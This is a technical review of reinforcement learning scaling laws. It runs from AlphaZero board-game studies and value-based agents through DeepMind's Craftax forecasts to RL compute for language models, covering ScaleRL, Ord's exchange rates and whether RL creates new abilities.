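Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AlphaZero agents to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of the board. Between random and perfect play, ten times the compute added about 500 Elo. Jones reports that an agent with twice its opponent's compute won roughly two thirds of the time, though the slope implies about 70%. He also varied the difficulty by using boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Each extra row and column multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven, and fits on small boards accurately forecast the results on larger ones. None of the later RL scaling studies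 in this report has matched this forecast across levels of difficulty.

*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) reports similar power laws for AlphaZero in Connect Four and Pentago, a game in which players try to line up five pieces and rotate parts of the board. In both games, playing strength grew as compute to the power 0.55, or 220 Elo for each tenfold increase in compute. The best network size grew as compute to the power 0.62 or 0.63. The trends flattened only when the agents approached perfect play. Prediction error on positions labelled by a game solver, the closest equivalent of a language model's test loss, predicted poorly how strength scaled.

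Elo ratings measure only relative skill, so adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would not change any predicted result. They also imply that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C, which is false in games like rock-paper-scissors. Most RL tasks have no opponent, so Elo can't be applied to them directly.

### Laws for value-based methods

Off-policy agents that learn values add the update-to-data ratio, which the board-game and policy-gradient studies did not examine. A developer short of experience can train more on each step, and a developer short of compute can train less. Rybkin and colleagues asked whether small runs can forecast this trade. For a fixed return, they fitted the experience D that an agent needs as

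D(σ) = D_min + (b/σ)^α

where σ is the update-to-data ratio and D_min is the experience needed however often the agent trains on it. Suppose D_min is 1 million steps, a ratio of 1 requires another million, and α is 0.5. Raising the ratio to 4 cuts the total from 2 million steps to 1.5 million, and raising it to 16 cuts it to 1.25 million. With the batch size unchanged, the compute triples in the first case and grows tenfold in the second.

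The forecast works only if the other settings change along with σ. Rybkin and colleagues found that the best batch size and the best learning rate both fall as power laws as σ rises. Frequent updates train the agent repeatedly on the same steps, and smaller batches reduce the resulting overfitting. Lower learning rates counter plasticity loss. The best batch size and learning rate had almost no correlation, unlike in supervised learning, where they depend on each other, so a developer can tune them separately.

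They tested this on 12 tasks with three algorithms: SAC, BRO (the BroNet agent) and PQL, a method for massively parallel simulators, which they ran on only one task. They fitted the laws without the two largest budgets, and the forecast of the best ratio matched the results at those budgets well. They extrapolated over a budget that combined compute and experience in the same units, because they considered return too arbitrary to extrapolate. Their laws therefore forecast how a developer should allocate a budget, but not the resulting score.

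Fu and colleagues added the size of the critic to the formula as a second term that shrinks with N:

D(σ, N) = D_min + (a/σ)^α + (b/N)^β

They fitted it separately on four tasks. The average error in the predicted amount of experience was 10.0% on the settings used in the fit, 14.9% on settings between them and 18.0% on settings beyond them. A prediction with an 18% error is useful to a developer who would otherwise guess, but it covers only the experience needed to reach a known score.

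Following the formula's general advice mattered more than matching its exact split. At the same compute, agents scaled only by raising the update ratio needed 26% more experience on average than agents that followed the fitted split, and agents scaled only by enlarging the critic needed 11% more. Fu and colleagues suggest enlarging the critic and raising the ratio slightly. Many combinations did about equally well, and the best one varied by task.

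Their rule for batch size limits the batch for small critics, which overfit to their own targets, and lets it grow with the critic up to a ceiling. Its predictions were off by 49% on average, but the rule was still useful because errors of that size did little harm. Batches two to four times the predicted size needed only 18% more experience, while batches between a sixteenth and an eighth of the predicted size needed 52% more.

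### Forecasts at ten and a hundred times the compute

In October 2026, Zheng and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the most complete attempt so far to predict gains from scaling. They tried to predict a large run's best settings, best network size and performance from small runs. They used A2C, a simple actor-critic method that learns from fresh experience, in StarPilot and in Craftax, a game in which the agent fights enemies and descends through levels.

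To measure performance, every trained agent played the same 1,024 reserved versions of a single-player game. For each pair of agents, the one with the higher return on a version won that round, and a tie counted as half a win. Elo ratings were then fitted to the win rates, with a random policy set at zero. Only the order of two returns matters, so winning by a large bonus counts the same as winning by a small margin.

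They first tested whether the best training settings could be predicted. At each of seven budgets from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ FLOPs (basic arithmetic operations), they tried 7 learning rates, 7 batch sizes and 4 network sizes, and resampled the repeated runs to find which settings were plausibly best. They fitted power laws to the results at budgets up to 10¹⁶ and used them to predict the best settings at 10¹⁷. The predicted settings gave an average return of 32.0 in StarPilot and 63.5 in Craftax, compared with 32.3 and 64.8 for the best settings tested.

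To find the best network size for a given budget, they trained networks of several widths on that budget and took the peak of a fitted parabola, as Hoffmann and colleagues had done with language models. They measured size as compute per frame because their networks reuse parameters across an image. The fits for size and Elo used budgets from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷.

| | StarPilot | Craftax |
|---|---|---|
| Best batch size grows as compute to the power | 0.39 | 0.26 |
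| Best learning rate changes as compute to the power | −0.023 | −0.082 |
| Best network size grows as compute to the power | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Elo gained per tenfold compute | 241 | 224 |
| Elo at 10¹⁸ FLOPs, forecast and best measured | 1,152 and 1,111 | 2,043 and 2,088 |
| Elo at 10¹⁹ FLOPs, forecast and measured | 1,393 and 1,312 | 2,267 and 2,186 |

Zheng and colleagues describe the learning-rate exponent for Craftax as slightly positive in their text. However, their table of fitted values lists it as negative, which matches the lower learning rates in their larger Craftax runs.

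The exponents for network size are close to the language-model value of 0.5, which is the most interesting result for anyone who hopes the recipe will transfer. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the network about 2.7 times larger and gather about 3.7 times as many frames, whereas the even split for language models multiplies both network size and data by 3.2. Zheng and colleagues tuned their settings for each budget, so their result supports Hilton and colleagues' suggestion that careful measurement would bring the exponent close to 0.5. However, the result comes from only two games and one algorithm, which is a small sample.

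At 10¹⁸ FLOPs, the forecast of the best network size was 31% too high in StarPilot and 3% too high in Craftax. Networks of the predicted size still performed almost as well as the best ones, coming within 8 Elo in StarPilot and 25 in Craftax. Fu and colleagues had also found that performance changed little near their optimum, which suggests that RL developers can use rough laws to allocate compute.

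The Elo gains mean that an agent should beat one trained with a tenth of the compute in about 80% of StarPilot rounds and about 78% of Craftax rounds. A similar line fitted to return did worse than the Elo line. In StarPilot it matched the small runs but extrapolated poorly, and in Craftax it didn't fit even the small runs.

The largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOPs, a hundred times more than any run in the fits. In Craftax the agent scored 54.0%, compared with the previous best published result of 20.6%. It played 135 billion frames, while the earlier agent played 4 billion. Zheng and colleagues note that they optimised compute and did not try to save data. This is sensible with a fast simulator, but a robot could never collect that much experience.

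Both of these runs came in about 80 Elo below the forecast, which Zheng and colleagues equate to an 11-point error in the win rate. By the fitted lines, 80 Elo is worth a little more than a doubling of compute, so the largest runs did about as well as the laws predicted for less than half the compute. Between 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹ FLOPs, the runs that used the predicted network size gained about 210 Elo on StarPilot, close to the expected 241, but only about 123 on Craftax, 55% of the expected 224. The gains may be starting to slow. A different network size might also have done better at 10¹⁹, since the team had enough compute to test only one.

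### When a smaller network wins

A smooth scaling law can miss local reversals in which network size is best. In Craftax, the larger of two networks did better at 10¹⁴ FLOPs, worse at 3 × 10¹⁴, and better again at 10¹⁵. For this reason, Zheng and colleagues excluded the 10¹⁴ budget from their Craftax fits for the settings. A developer whose experiments stopped at 3 × 10¹⁴ would have concluded that the best network shrinks as compute grows.

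Zheng and colleagues suggest that the cause is the order in which the agent learns its skills. On most levels of Craftax, the agent has to defeat eight enemies to unlock the door to the next level. On the first level the door is always open, but it is surrounded by stone inside a mountain, and reaching it is harder than beating the enemies. The agents learned to fight first. At around 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs they learned to enter the dungeon and stopped fighting on the way. They had swapped one skill for another, so they did not need more capacity, and the smaller network did better because it trained on more frames with the same compute. Records of which achievements the agents unlocked fit this account, but Zheng and colleagues call it a conjecture.

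They connect it to a problem that Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, had described. It needs two conditions. The agent's skills must interfere with one another because they share a network, and the agent's current ability must determine how much it can learn next. In their smallest example, an agent faces two situations at random and must pick the right one of two actions in each. J₁ and J₂ are its chances of being right. Under a policy gradient the chances change at the rates

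change in J₁ = 2·J₁²(1 − J₁)² − J₁(1 − J₁)·J₂(1 − J₂)

change in J₂ = 2·J₂²(1 − J₂)² − J₁(1 − J₁)·J₂(1 − J₂)

Suppose the agent is right 10% of the time in the first situation and 50% in the second. The formulas give rates of change of −0.006 for the first skill and +0.10 for the second, so the agent gets worse at the first while it improves at the second. If the first skill has fallen to 5% by the time the agent has mastered the second, it then improves at a rate of only 0.0045. The total score plateaus, and a developer might think that training had finished.

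Supervised learning has the same interference but no plateau, because the learner gets a strong correction every time it is wrong. An agent that learns from reward gets a useful signal only when it happens to choose correctly. If J is the probability of choosing correctly, the learning signal for a skill is proportional to 1 − J under supervision and to J(1 − J) under a policy gradient, so when J is 1%, the agent's signal is a hundred times weaker. This is a good reason to expect smoother scaling from next-token prediction than from on-policy RL. Schaul and colleagues also found that adding skills makes the plateaus worse. With eight situations, most runs passed through several plateaus, each exponentially longer than the one before.

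The two-situation example matches Craftax only loosely. Its agent keeps the skill it learned first and is slow to learn the other, whereas the Craftax agents dropped a skill they already had because the game no longer required it. Still, both problems arise because the agent's changing behaviour determines what it practises, and Zheng and colleagues think another learning algorithm might scale differently.

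AlphaZero also has reversals, and they are more serious because they don't go away with scale. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) trained agents on Checkers and Oware, a game in which players capture seeds from a board. Elo rose steadily with network size and then fell. Perfect play doesn't explain the fall, because Oware agents trained with other settings reached higher ratings.

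They attribute the difference to how the number of possible positions changes during a game. In Connect Four and Pentago, players add pieces, so this number keeps growing and the most common positions are openings. Position frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which the hundredth most common item appears about a hundredth as often as the most common one. Agents learn positions roughly in order of frequency, and one theory of language-model scaling derives its power laws from the same pattern. In Checkers and Oware, players remove pieces, and many games end in the same few nearly empty positions. Larger networks learned these common endings better but got worse at openings, which matter far more for winning. The largest Oware network learned the openings and later forgot them.

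Neumann and Gros think the openings are vulnerable because their values keep changing as the agent improves, while the value of a nearly finished game stays fixed. But removing late positions from the training data didn't solve the problem, so the explanation is incomplete. A developer could at least check a game's structure before trusting an extrapolation, though two games of each kind are weak evidence for a rule.

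### Rankings that change with the amount of data

Even with a dependable scaling law for one algorithm, a developer wouldn't know which algorithm to enlarge. Korkmaz (2026), in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, compared methods on Atari games after 100,000 interactions and after 200 million frames. After 200 million frames, the leaders were methods such as C51 and IQN, which learn the whole distribution of possible returns, not just the average. After 100,000 interactions, both did worse than the dueling network, a simpler 2016 design that separately estimates how good a state is and how much each action adds. On a scale where random play is 0 and a human player is 1, the dueling network had a median score of 0.23, compared with 0.09 for C51 and 0.05 for IQN.

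Researchers working with little data had assumed that the best algorithms at 200 million frames were also the strongest baselines at 100,000 interactions. DRQ, which trains on altered copies of the game images, had a reported lead of 82% over one of those algorithms. Korkmaz found that its lead over the plain dueling network it builds on was 11%, and a later reimplementation of DRQ did worse than the dueling network. Whether the ranking reverses with little data depends partly on the choice of average. By mean score, C51 (0.31) was slightly ahead of the dueling network (0.29) even with little data, though IQN (0.21) was still behind.

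The theory behind the reversal is simple enough to work through. Regret is the total reward that an agent misses, compared with the best policy, while it learns. For an agent that estimates values as a weighted sum of d features, a known bound on regret over K episodes is roughly

d·√K + √d·I·K

where I measures how badly the features can represent the true values. The first term is the cost of learning d weights, and the second is the cost of a model that can't fit. Take a small model with d = 25 and I = 0.02, and a large one with d = 100 and I = 0.001. After 10,000 episodes the small model's regret is about 3,500 and the large one's 10,100. After 100 million episodes the figures are about 10 million and 2 million, so the large model is far ahead. Korkmaz proves that such reversals occur for the worst environments in this simple setting. The proof doesn't show where Atari agents cross over,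 or that every pair of algorithms does.

Published small-scale comparisons may therefore have steered researchers away from methods that would have performed better with more data. The low ranking of one-step TD learning on long tasks might also change with more data, since Park, Frans and colleagues tested it only up to a billion transitions.

### What a general law would need to show

A general law would have to hold over a much wider range of compute. Chinchilla's training took around 6 × 10²³ FLOPs, estimated at about six per parameter per training token. That is about 60,000 times the compute of the largest run by Zheng and colleagues, whose forecasts were already too high after a hundredfold extrapolation. Forecasts for RL on language models extrapolate less far. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) predicts the second half of a run from the first, and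 *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds extrapolation in mathematics highly reliable up to about twice the compute.

The forecast also has to be in units that a developer can use. Elo fits well, but a gain of 200 points doesn't show how much better a robot will do its job, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that Elo has no direct link to the underlying task. Elo also fails entirely on the tasks where a forecast would be most valuable. If a task gives a single reward at the end and no agent ever completes it, every round is a tie and all the ratings are equal, so there is nothing to extrapolate from the small runs. Forecasting would then require another measure that improves before the first success, as next-token loss does in language modelling. The critic's classification loss in contrastive RL is a candidate, but it would have to anticipate the sudden jumps in performance that Wang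 and colleagues saw at particular network depths.

A scaling law for reinforcement learning needs to include task difficulty as a variable. Jones did this with the size of a Hex board, and Hilton and colleagues did it with the horizon of a toy task. The value-based studies and the DeepMind study did not include difficulty as a variable, so a developer with a law for 500-step tasks cannot adjust it for 4,000-step tasks. If Park is right about TD learning, the adjustment would be large and would grow with the horizon. A law that included the horizon would also quantify his disagreement with the researchers who enlarge value networks.

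The law would also have to cover several algorithms on the same axes, so that it could predict where one overtakes another. It should also come with a way to recognise the tasks on which it will fail. Zheng and colleagues doubt that arbitrary RL environments have scaling laws at all, because the way a game gives rewards can change the order in which an agent learns. A narrower law with a reliable warning would still be useful. In Oware, the warning sign appeared in a list of the most common positions, which a developer can compile from small agents before training a large one.

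## What large reinforcement learning runs on language models show

Developers have used far more compute on RL for language models than researchers used on the game agents behind the Elo forecasts. One language-model run in 2025 took 100,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for an hour). At 10¹⁵ operations a second per GPU, that is about 3.6 × 10²³ operations, or 36,000 times the compute of the longest Craftax run. Pretraining also makes RL easier, because the model can already solve a fair share of problems before its first reward. Developers mostly train the model with policy gradients on sampled outcomes, so Park's worry about errors building up through bootstrapping largely doesn't apply. If RL scales as pretraining did in any setting, it should do so with language models.

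### The training loop

The 100,000-hour run comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), who spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on the experiments in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They mostly used a model with 8 billion parameters that had already trained on worked solutions. Their RL problems came from Polaris-53K, a set of about 53,000 maths problems with known answers. Each turn of the loop has four steps:

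1. The learner draws 48 problems as prompts, and the model writes 16 solutions to each. Each solution is a rollout, with up to 12,288 tokens of working and 2,048 for the final write-up.
2. A program compares each final answer with the known one and gives a verifiable reward of +1 or −1.
3. The learner subtracts the average reward of the 16 attempts at the same problem.
4. A policy-gradient update makes the tokens of better-than-average solutions more likely and those of worse ones less likely.

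This method, called GRPO, computes its baseline from the 16 attempts, so it needs no value network. If all 16 attempts succeed or all 16 fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Khatri and colleagues left such problems out of the update. They also permanently removed any problem that the model solved at least 90% of the time.

Most of the hardware writes solutions. In the standard setup, 64 of the 80 processors did this while the other 16 computed updates. The writers don't wait for each new version of the model, so a solution may come from a policy up to eight updates old. To correct for the delay, the learner multiplies each token's weight by

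ρ = (probability under the current policy) / (probability under the policy that wrote it)

and caps ρ so that no single token dominates. A token whose probability has risen from 0.5 to 0.6 counts 1.2 times.

One pass over the problems takes about 1,000 updates and 1,500 GPU-hours, so a run of 16,000 GPU-hours makes roughly ten passes. In this study, extra compute mostly goes to repeated attempts at the same problems.

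### A curve with a ceiling

To measure progress, Khatri and colleagues kept 1,000 problems out of training and had the model attempt each of them 16 times after every 100 updates. They fitted the average pass rate R at compute C with

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling and B sets how steeply the curve rises. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain.

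With B = 1, the model has made 75% of its gain at three times the midpoint compute and 90% at nine times. A model that starts at 20% with a ceiling of 60% would therefore reach 40% at the midpoint, 50% at three times that compute and 56% at nine times. The team's final recipe, ScaleRL, had a B of about 2 in one set of fits. At B = 2, a model makes 90% of its gain by three times the midpoint compute and 99% by nine times.

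The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the largest run and extrapolated it to 100,000. The model's success rate followed the forecast closely, and the fitted curve had a ceiling of 0.645. A power law fitted to the same stretch predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem. When the researchers left out more of the early data, the power law's ceiling dropped to 0.74, while the S-shaped curve's ceiling stayed at 0.645.

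Forecasting the second half of a run is fairly easy if the curve has already begun to flatten. The team ran a stronger test on Llama-4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, fitting the first 16,000 hours and extrapolating to 45,000. The forecast was accurate again. But the fits exclude roughly the first 1,500 hours, when the pass rate climbs quickly, and they work only for stable recipes. The team's baseline method broke down after about 3,500 hours, when the length limit was cutting off more than 10% of the solutions, and the formula could not have predicted this.

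The ceiling seems to separate RL sharply from pretraining and its power laws. The formulas are closer than they look. Far above the midpoint, the S-curve turns into

R(C) ≈ A − D / C^B

where D is a constant. This is a power law approaching a limit, and Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for pretraining also approaches a limit, the loss of a perfect predictor.

The more important difference is that developers used extra compute in pretraining to train larger networks on new text, whereas the ScaleRL formula describes one network trained on one set of problems. A small language model trained repeatedly on the same small corpus would level off too. The flattening therefore shows that more passes stop helping, but not what would happen if developers enlarged the model and the problem set along with the compute. Khatri and colleagues list laws that cover model size, pretraining compute and RL data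 as future work.

### What moves the ceiling

One of the largest improvements came from correcting a rounding problem. The processors that generate solutions and the ones that compute updates run different software, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The ratio ρ then differs from 1 even when the policy hasn't changed. Khatri and colleagues reduced the mismatch by computing the model's last layer with 32-bit numbers on both sides, and the fitted ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. Three repeated runs differed by less than 0.02, so the increase was not just variation between runs. Someone who saw only the first curve could have concluded that RL could not improve the model further, when rounding error was lowering the ceiling.

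The size of the gain from the 32-bit calculation depended on the rest of the recipe. Removing it from the finished ScaleRL recipe barely hurt the 8-billion-parameter model's performance, but Scout did worse. The team kept it because a change that looks redundant at one scale can matter at another.

| Change | Speed of progress | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions written continuously, without waiting for updates | Much faster | Slightly higher |
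| 32-bit numbers in the last layer | Little information | 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Retiring problems the model already solves | Better | Higher |
| Larger batches | Slower at first | Higher |
| Up to 32,000 tokens per solution instead of 14,000 | Slower at first | Higher |
| More attempts at each of fewer problems | About the same | About the same |
| A larger model | Much faster | Much higher |

Longer solutions and larger batches both performed worse than the alternatives early in training but better later, so a developer who compared them on a small compute budget would have chosen wrongly. With small batches, scores on outside tests stopped improving while the pass rate on the held-out problems kept rising. The held-out problems come from the same collection as the training problems, so a forecast of the pass rate may not predict scores on other tests.

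The results of the larger model, Scout, are the best hint that the language-model recipe transfers. Scout passed the 8-billion-parameter model's best result with a sixth of the RL compute and had a much higher performance ceiling. But the two models differ in architecture and pretraining as well as size, and two models are too few to fit a scaling law.

### Ord's exchange rates

Ord reached a much gloomier view in October 2025. He compared using extra compute to train the model with more RL against using it to let the finished model write more tokens before it answers, which he calls inference-scaling. His main evidence is two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model (a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering). Both show accuracy on AIME problems. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, but each axis appears to span a factor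 of about 100.

A 100-fold increase in inference raised the model's accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. The RL line is therefore about half as steep on a logarithmic axis. Ord concludes that going from 20% to 80% takes 100 times as much inference or 10,000 times as much RL compute. A later chart for o3 is roughly consistent with this, with accuracy rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute.

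The estimate of 10,000 times the compute is rough. A gain of 33 points over two tenfold increases in compute is 16.5 points per increase. At that rate, a gain of 60 points would take about 3.6 tenfold increases, or 4,300 times the compute. The o3 chart gives 15.5 points per tenfold increase, or about 7,400 times the compute for the same gain. Both results are within a factor of three of 10,000, but small errors in reading the slope change the estimate a lot because the slope is used to calculate an exponent.

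Ord also checks his rule against whole models. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times the RL compute of o1, and o1 needs around three times as many tokens as o3 to perform as well. He finds a similar gap between o3 and GPT-5 on software tasks and graduate-level science questions. This fits the rule if GPT-5 had another tenfold increase in RL compute, but Ord is inferring that increase, so the match adds little evidence.

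Each GPT generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the last. Jones and Epoch AI both estimated that matching a hundredfold increase in training compute would take roughly 1,000 times more inference compute. RL needs twice as many tenfold increases in compute as inference does for the same gain, so matching one GPT generation through RL would take roughly a million times more RL compute.

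Jones got his estimate from a board game, and it may not carry over to language models. The result is also very sensitive to the inputs. If the true inference figure were 300 and RL needed 1.8 times as many orders of magnitude of compute (the ratio that the 4,300-fold reading implies), the answer would be about 30,000. That is far below a million but still more compute than any company could add once RL costs as much as pretraining, so Ord's conclusion is more reliable than his number.

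The ScaleRL curves rise much faster, but they level off. With B at 2, a run goes from 20% to 80% of its total gain on four times the compute. That gain ends at a ceiling near 0.6, so further passes would never get the model to solve 80% of those problems. A single curve of that shape can't produce a straight line over four powers of ten. OpenAI probably also enlarged or changed other things along the way, such as the problem set or the length of solutions, and the charts don't show which. Ord's rule may describe the gains from one company's methods between late 2024 and mid-2025 better than it describes RL itself.

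The other half of Ord's argument is about cost. Early RL runs were so small that scaling them up added little to the total cost of training. If RL at first adds 1% to the cost of pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total only from 1.01 to 1.1 times that cost. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times the cost of pretraining, which is 5.5 times as much. Ord thinks developers had already increased RL compute about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost, and that perhaps one more cheap tenfold increase remained.

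### Whether pretraining had stalled

In Ord's account, RL kept progress going after the scaling of pretraining stalled, and once RL becomes too expensive, more compute can only be used for longer thinking. When he wrote, the evidence of a stall available outside the labs was mostly disappointment with a few large models. The loss figures that OpenAI published in Pachocki's November 2026 post allow a better check of whether pretraining had stalled.

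The loss figures support Ord for the period he was describing. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The main exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model with a clearly lower loss, so more pretraining still worked when OpenAI paid for it. Pretraining began to improve quickly with GPT-5.3. Cotra and Denain place the break in February 2026, four months after Ord's essay, so forecasts that treat the stall as permanent are out of date.

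Ord suspects that the shape of the new curve is an artifact of how OpenAI measured it. One worry is that the company tested its models on its own code, and newer models have trained on more code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, compared loss on code, web text and a third mixture for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and found that the choice of text made little difference to his results. This weakens the objection, but OpenAI's models may differ. Mowshowitz doubts that the curve is an artifact, though he notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small.

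It is also unclear how much the faster fall in loss improves capability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the loss broke its trend but two broad indices of capability did not. Researchers at the evaluator METR tentatively explain this mismatch by differences in how well models use extra output tokens.

The return of pretraining weakens Ord's picture of the two training stages as rival uses of compute, though it doesn't change his exchange rate between RL and inference. The larger model in the ScaleRL study learned faster and reached a higher ceiling, and Bansal and colleagues found that additional mathematical pretraining made the gain from RL much larger. If better pretraining makes each unit of RL compute more productive, the compute needed for a given gain from RL will keep changing, and a rate from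 2025 may overstate how much a newer model needs.

### How much RL has added at the frontier

Models with almost the same pretraining loss can differ a good deal in capability. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists figures that Kaplan published in December 2026, using a capability index that combines many tests:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
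| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

OpenAI's o1 scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o, and o3, which used more than ten times as much RL compute as o1, scored another 6.5 points higher. Pretraining GPT-4.5 to a lower loss gave it a respectable 10-point gain over GPT-4o, but it still scored 12 points below o3.

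These gains aren't due to RL training alone. Epoch AI points out that heavier RL, longer inference and written-out reasoning all arrived within the same few months, so comparing models can't separate their effects. Ord found that most of the first jump came from longer reasoning, about 30 times longer in one example, while RL with the length held fixed gave a smaller boost. But the base model couldn't make good use of such long reasoning before RL training, so the gain isn't entirely due to inference either.

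Ivanov estimated the share of progress that comes from everything after pretraining. For 19 open-weight reasoning models, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, he predicted each model's capability score from its base model's loss and its release date. Among models with equal loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year, which is about half (plausible range 35% to 75%) of the rate at which the best open-weight models improved overall. RL, other fine-tuning and longer inference therefore account for about half of recent progress in that group. Ivanov doesn't know whether the result holds for the closed laboratories.

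Some evidence also supports Ord's expectation that RL produces narrower gains. Epoch AI found that progress on one of its four measures did not accelerate when reasoning models arrived. That measure is a set of unusual programming tasks in which the model gets five attempts and no outside tools. One possible explanation, according to Epoch, is that recent RL training hasn't focused on that kind of task.

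RL may also have brought a lasting increase in the speed of progress. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress on a capability index roughly doubled in speed once, in 2024, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. The obvious candidate for the cause is large-scale RL for reasoning, which would have reached Anthropic later, but others credit Anthropic's speed-up to AI agents that help write its code. If nostalgebraist is right, RL raised the rate of progress without making it accelerate further. That is better than Ord expected, because he thought the cheap gains were nearly over.

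### RL's share of training compute

DeepSeek published the clearest figure for RL compute. According to Khatri and colleagues, RL for its model R1-Zero took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the compute used for pretraining. RL's share then rose quickly. xAI increased RL compute about tenfold between Grok 3 and Grok 4, and a chart at Grok 4's launch in July 2025 suggested that RL compute had caught up with pretraining compute. In October 2025 Ord guessed that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had nearly reached that point.

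More recently, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, as writing that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, often far less. The disclosure gives no separate figure for RL. Ord had put the pretraining of a frontier model at about 10²⁵ operations. If Anthropic's pretraining runs were still that size, RL could have used anywhere from a small fraction of that amount to about nine times as much, so the total hardly narrows RL's share. It does show that capability kept rising without the enormous training runs that Ord's exchange rates would require, and better methods and data must have made up much of the difference.

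The share also depends on what counts as RL compute, so comparisons between laboratories are rough at best. Generating solutions used four fifths of the processors in the ScaleRL setup, and a company that generates training text with a model trained by RL might count that compute as either pretraining or RL.

### New abilities, or better access to old ones

Researchers also disagree about what RL compute adds. Raschka says pretraining gives a model knowledge, and fine-tuning and RL let the model access it. Pachocki similarly sees modern AI as mostly ways to harness pretraining. If they are right, pretraining limits what a model can do, and RL brings it closer to that limit. Others think RL can teach a language model to do things the base model couldn't do at all, as it taught AlphaZero chess.

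Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University tested the first view in their 2025 paper *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They gave base models and their RL-trained versions many attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The RL-trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models caught up and went ahead when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. The team concluded that RL had made the models better at choosing among solutions they could already produce, but that the models had lost some of the others.

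A simple example shows how both results can hold at once. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance on every problem. It solves 5% of them with one attempt, but with 64 attempts it solves

1 − 0.95⁶⁴ ≈ 96%

of them. Suppose RL produces a model that always solves half the problems and never solves the others. It scores 50% with one attempt and 50% with 64. Most users would prefer the second model, yet it has lost the ability to solve half the problems. RL tends to push in this direction because each update makes whatever worked more likely, and the model gradually stops trying alternatives. Developers now use several techniques to slow this loss of variety, and it isn't a fixed property of RL.

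Counting a problem as solved if any of hundreds of attempts is correct gives a base model credit for luck as well as reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 blind guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. A model that has narrowed the answer to a few dozen candidates would almost certainly find it in that many attempts. This makes the comparison weakest at high numbers of attempts, where the base model looks best.

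The ScaleRL study cites a more direct reply from a project called ProRL, which trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with RL for 16,000 GPU-hours on a mixture of reasoning tasks. ProRL reported that the model found solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities and rivalled larger models on some tests. Measures to keep training stable included periodic resets of the policy and a penalty for moving too far from an earlier one. On ProRL's account, short runs on narrow sets of problems had made RL look more limited than it is.

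The results of Bansal and colleagues fit parts of both views. RL straight after pretraining didn't narrow their model, but the base model's success over several attempts predicted how much RL would improve it, as the first view would suggest.

The larger ScaleRL model's higher ceiling also fits the first view, since a stronger base model would have more for training to bring out. But the precision fix also moved the ceiling without changing the base model, so the training method accounts for at least some of the gap between a trained model and its apparent limit. The team measured average success over 16 attempts, which can rise even as the model becomes able to solve fewer problems, so their curves aren't enough to settle the question.

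Part of the dispute is over what counts as a new ability. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so in principle a base model can already write any proof, though it may need an impractical number of attempts. On the 20-choice task described earlier, a base model that got each choice right half the time would succeed about once in a million attempts. If RL raised its accuracy to 95% per choice, it would succeed more than once in 3 attempts. RL would only have made the model more reliable at choices it could already get right, but for anyone who wants the task done, the ability would be new. The distinction between greater reliability and a new ability matters most for a step that the base model would practically never take, such as an idea absent from its training data. RL can't reinforce such a step until the model takes it by chance.

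### What would settle it

A good test would start with several base models from one family that differ only in pretraining compute. Researchers would train copies of each with RL at several budgets, on problem sets of several sizes, and fit a ceiling to every combination. They would then give every model, including the base models, up to 10,000 attempts at new problems in a formal language whose checker rejects lucky guesses. They would need that many because 1,000 straight failures only rule out, at 95% confidence, a success rate above about 0.3%.

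If success over 10,000 attempts stayed at the base model's level however much RL compute the researchers used, RL would be bringing out what pretraining supplied. The ceilings would then rise mainly with pretraining, and developers should divide their compute accordingly. If the number of problems solved kept growing with RL compute and the supply of problems, RL would be adding abilities that pretraining didn't supply. The problem set should also include long tasks made up of steps the base model can do, and tasks that need a step it never takes in 10,000 tries, because RL could succeed on the first kind and fail on the second.

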